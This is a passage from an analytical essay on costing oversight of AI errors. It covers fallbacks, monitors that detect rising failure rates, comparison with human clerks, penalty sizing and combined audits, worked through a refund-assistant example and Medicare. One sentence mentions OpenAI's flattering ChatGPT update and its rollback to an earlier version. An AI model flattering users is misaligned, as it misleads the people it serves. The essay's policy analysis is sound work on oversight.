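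extra cost of the fallback per task < (AI failure rate − fallback failure rate) × harm per failure

In one of deVadoss's simulations, a system's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 tasks. A monitor raised the alarm after an average of 55 more tasks, and a fallback that failed 1% of the time took over. This cut failures from about 220 to 41. Withdrawing the system reduced the total loss if each task done by the fallback cost 15% as much as a failure, but increased it if each cost 20% as much. The number of failures was the same in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at failures would have missed the difference.

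If a clerk takes five minutes to decide a refund, again at $40 an hour, each decision costs $3.33. Even a clerk who never made a mistake would save customers only six cents per refund. DeVadoss's proof assumes that the fallback makes fewer errors than the AI system, but clerks may well make more. If they erred once in 100 refunds, errors would double to 100,000 a month and customers would lose an extra $600,000. The regulator's official total would still fall to zero if it counted only AI errors.

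| Option | Errors a month | Loss to customers | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the assistant | 50,000 | $600,000 | None |
| Replace it with clerks | 100,000 | $1.2 million | $33 million a month |
| Use clerks only for second-language customers | 30,000 | $360,000 | $3.3 million a month |
| Fix the assistant's errors with second-language customers | 22,200 | $267,000 | $50,000 once |

The table assumes that clerks treat both groups of customers equally well, and it uses an invented price for the fix. DeVadoss would require companies to disclose what their fallback costs and how often they use it. That would help, although a company that wanted to keep a bad system would have a reason to exaggerate the cost. The regulator should also ask about fallbacks other than human staff. For example, OpenAI's fallback for its flattering ChatGPT update was an earlier version.

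### Comparison with poor human performance

Comparing an AI system with people can also excuse harm that the company could easily prevent. The assistant makes half as many errors as the clerks, so the shop could claim that customers are already better off and that it has nothing to fix. But the clerks' error rate may be high because the shop trained them badly or rushed them, in which case the shop would be judging the software that replaced them against the results of its own poor management.

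The assistant's error rate for second-language customers is three times the clerks', so these customers face 30,000 errors a month instead of the 10,000 they would face with clerks. The overall comparison doesn't show this because the assistant makes far fewer errors with everyone else.

Human performance is a reasonable guide to whether to withdraw a system, but a poor one to whether the company has done enough, because that depends on what a repair would cost. The shop should make the $50,000 fix however badly the clerks performed, because it would save second-language customers $333,000 in its first month. If halving the remaining errors cost $20 million, the shop would have a much better argument for leaving them.

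### Penalties that are too large or too small

Large penalties for AI errors can have the same effect as counting only AI failures. If the shop expected to pay more than $33 million a month in penalties, it could save money by hiring the clerks, but its customers would suffer twice as many errors. Penalties of $10,000 per wrong refund would total far more than that. Applying the same penalty to human and AI errors largely solves this problem. Switching to clerks would then double the shop's penalties, so it would do better to repair the assistant.

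Overlapping cases can also make penalties too large. Suppose a regulator orders the shop to repay a year's losses of $7.2 million, a class action wins the same amount for the same customers, and a sample-based penalty adds that amount again. The shop would pay three times for one set of errors. A legislature could prevent this by requiring each court or agency to deduct what the shop had already paid.

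Penalties that are too small are probably the greater risk when a company profits from its errors. Fixing all the underpayments would cost the shop $600,000 a month in extra refunds, plus the cost of the software. If it expected to pay only 6% of its customers' losses in penalties, or about $36,000 a month, it would make more money by doing nothing. A smaller penalty might be enough for a wrong museum date, since a search engine gains little from the error.

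The Siri settlement shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has paid too little. Apple settled for $95 million, about 6% of the roughly $1.5 billion that lawyers for the customers estimated it might have owed if it had lost at trial (Fortune, 2025). That estimate was based on wiretapping and privacy laws, not on a measurement of harm. The settlement could be more than the harm if most of the recordings were of a few seconds of kitchen noise, or far less if many people heard private medical conversations. Fortune also reported that only 3% to 5% of eligible customers were likely to claim, but Open Class Actions says that none of the unclaimed money goes back to Apple, so the low claim rate doesn't show that the company paid too little.

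### Combining samples, reports and refund records

The designs do different jobs, so combining them can cost less than using one for everything. The shop could start by checking a random sample of 2,000 refunds for $6,700 to measure its error rate. Its staff could read the 250 complaints for another $800. If the complaints suggested a problem with refunds to second-language customers, staff could check 312 of that group's refunds for about $1,000.

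Once the shop understood the cause, it could correct the program and use its records to find everyone it had underpaid. Suppose the recalculation costs $4,000 and is as accurate as the one an agency might order. The shop would return $540,000 to customers and pay another $119,000 by mistake. The whole process would cost about $132,000, while the automated review would cost $469,000 and return less.

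The comparison is somewhat unfair to automated review, since the corrected program can be this accurate only if the errors have a clear cause. If the assistant misread customers in hundreds of unrelated ways, the shop might never be able to write such a program. If the shop can write one, the combination still works well as volume grows. With ten times as many refunds, finding the problem would cost about $16,000 instead of $8,500. The cost of recalculation and mistaken payments would rise tenfold, but so would the money returned.

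Medicare already combines most of these methods. Software rejects many incorrect claims before payment, random samples measure the error rate, and contractors investigate complaints and suspicious billing patterns. Contractors also check 20 to 40 claims at a time from providers with unusually high error rates, then teach them how to avoid the errors. CMS estimates that its work to protect Medicare from fraud and error saved $14.60 for every dollar spent, though much of that is money it predicts it would otherwise have paid to providers it expelled. The share of Medicare payments that were improper was 9.51% in 2017, 6.26% in 2021 and 7.66% in 2024. Some of these payments only lacked paperwork, but even so, the figures don't suggest that a well-funded combination of methods steadily reduces errors.

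Rules set in advance can also make lawsuits cheaper. If companies filed maximum failure rates with a regulator, as deVadoss proposes, lawyers would no longer have to argue about how many errors a careful company would allow. They would still have to prove the actual rate and show who lost money.

A combination built around refund records wouldn't work for a chatbot's health advice, because no program can recalculate the right answer and the checkers need more expertise. If a physician took 20 minutes per reply at $150 an hour, checking a sample of 2,000 would cost $100,000. The 30,000 checks needed to rule out a harm as rare as 1 in 10,000 conversations would cost $1.5 million. A company with hundreds of millions of users could afford this, but a small developer probably couldn't.

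### Data for choosing a combination

To find the best combination, researchers would have to compare the full cost of each one:

total cost = remaining harm + cost of oversight + cost of acting wrongly

Mistaken payments, unnecessary withdrawals and delays to useful updates belong in the last term. Companies and regulators would need to record how many cases people checked, how long each check took, how many flags were false and how much money reached the people harmed. They would also need the fallback's cost and error rate, measured the same way as the AI system's. They should break down the errors and losses by group, because a method may save money by missing the customers who are worst off.

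The costs of pooled AI reports and agency test cases, which this comparison requires, do not seem to have been published. The proposed trial with 320 shops could supply some of the data if each shop also recorded its spending. Researchers could assign some shops to use samples alone, some to add pooled reports and repayment from records, and others to use full automated review.

The researchers would also have to decide how to count money that moves from one party to another. When the assistant underpays a customer by $12, the shop keeps the $12, but an hour spent checking refunds can't be recovered. An economist adding up costs to society might hesitate to spend $469,000 to return $480,000 to customers. A consumer regulator would give the customers' loss much more weight, and would also count any future errors that the review prevented. The researchers should report these amounts separately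 so that readers can apply their own weights.
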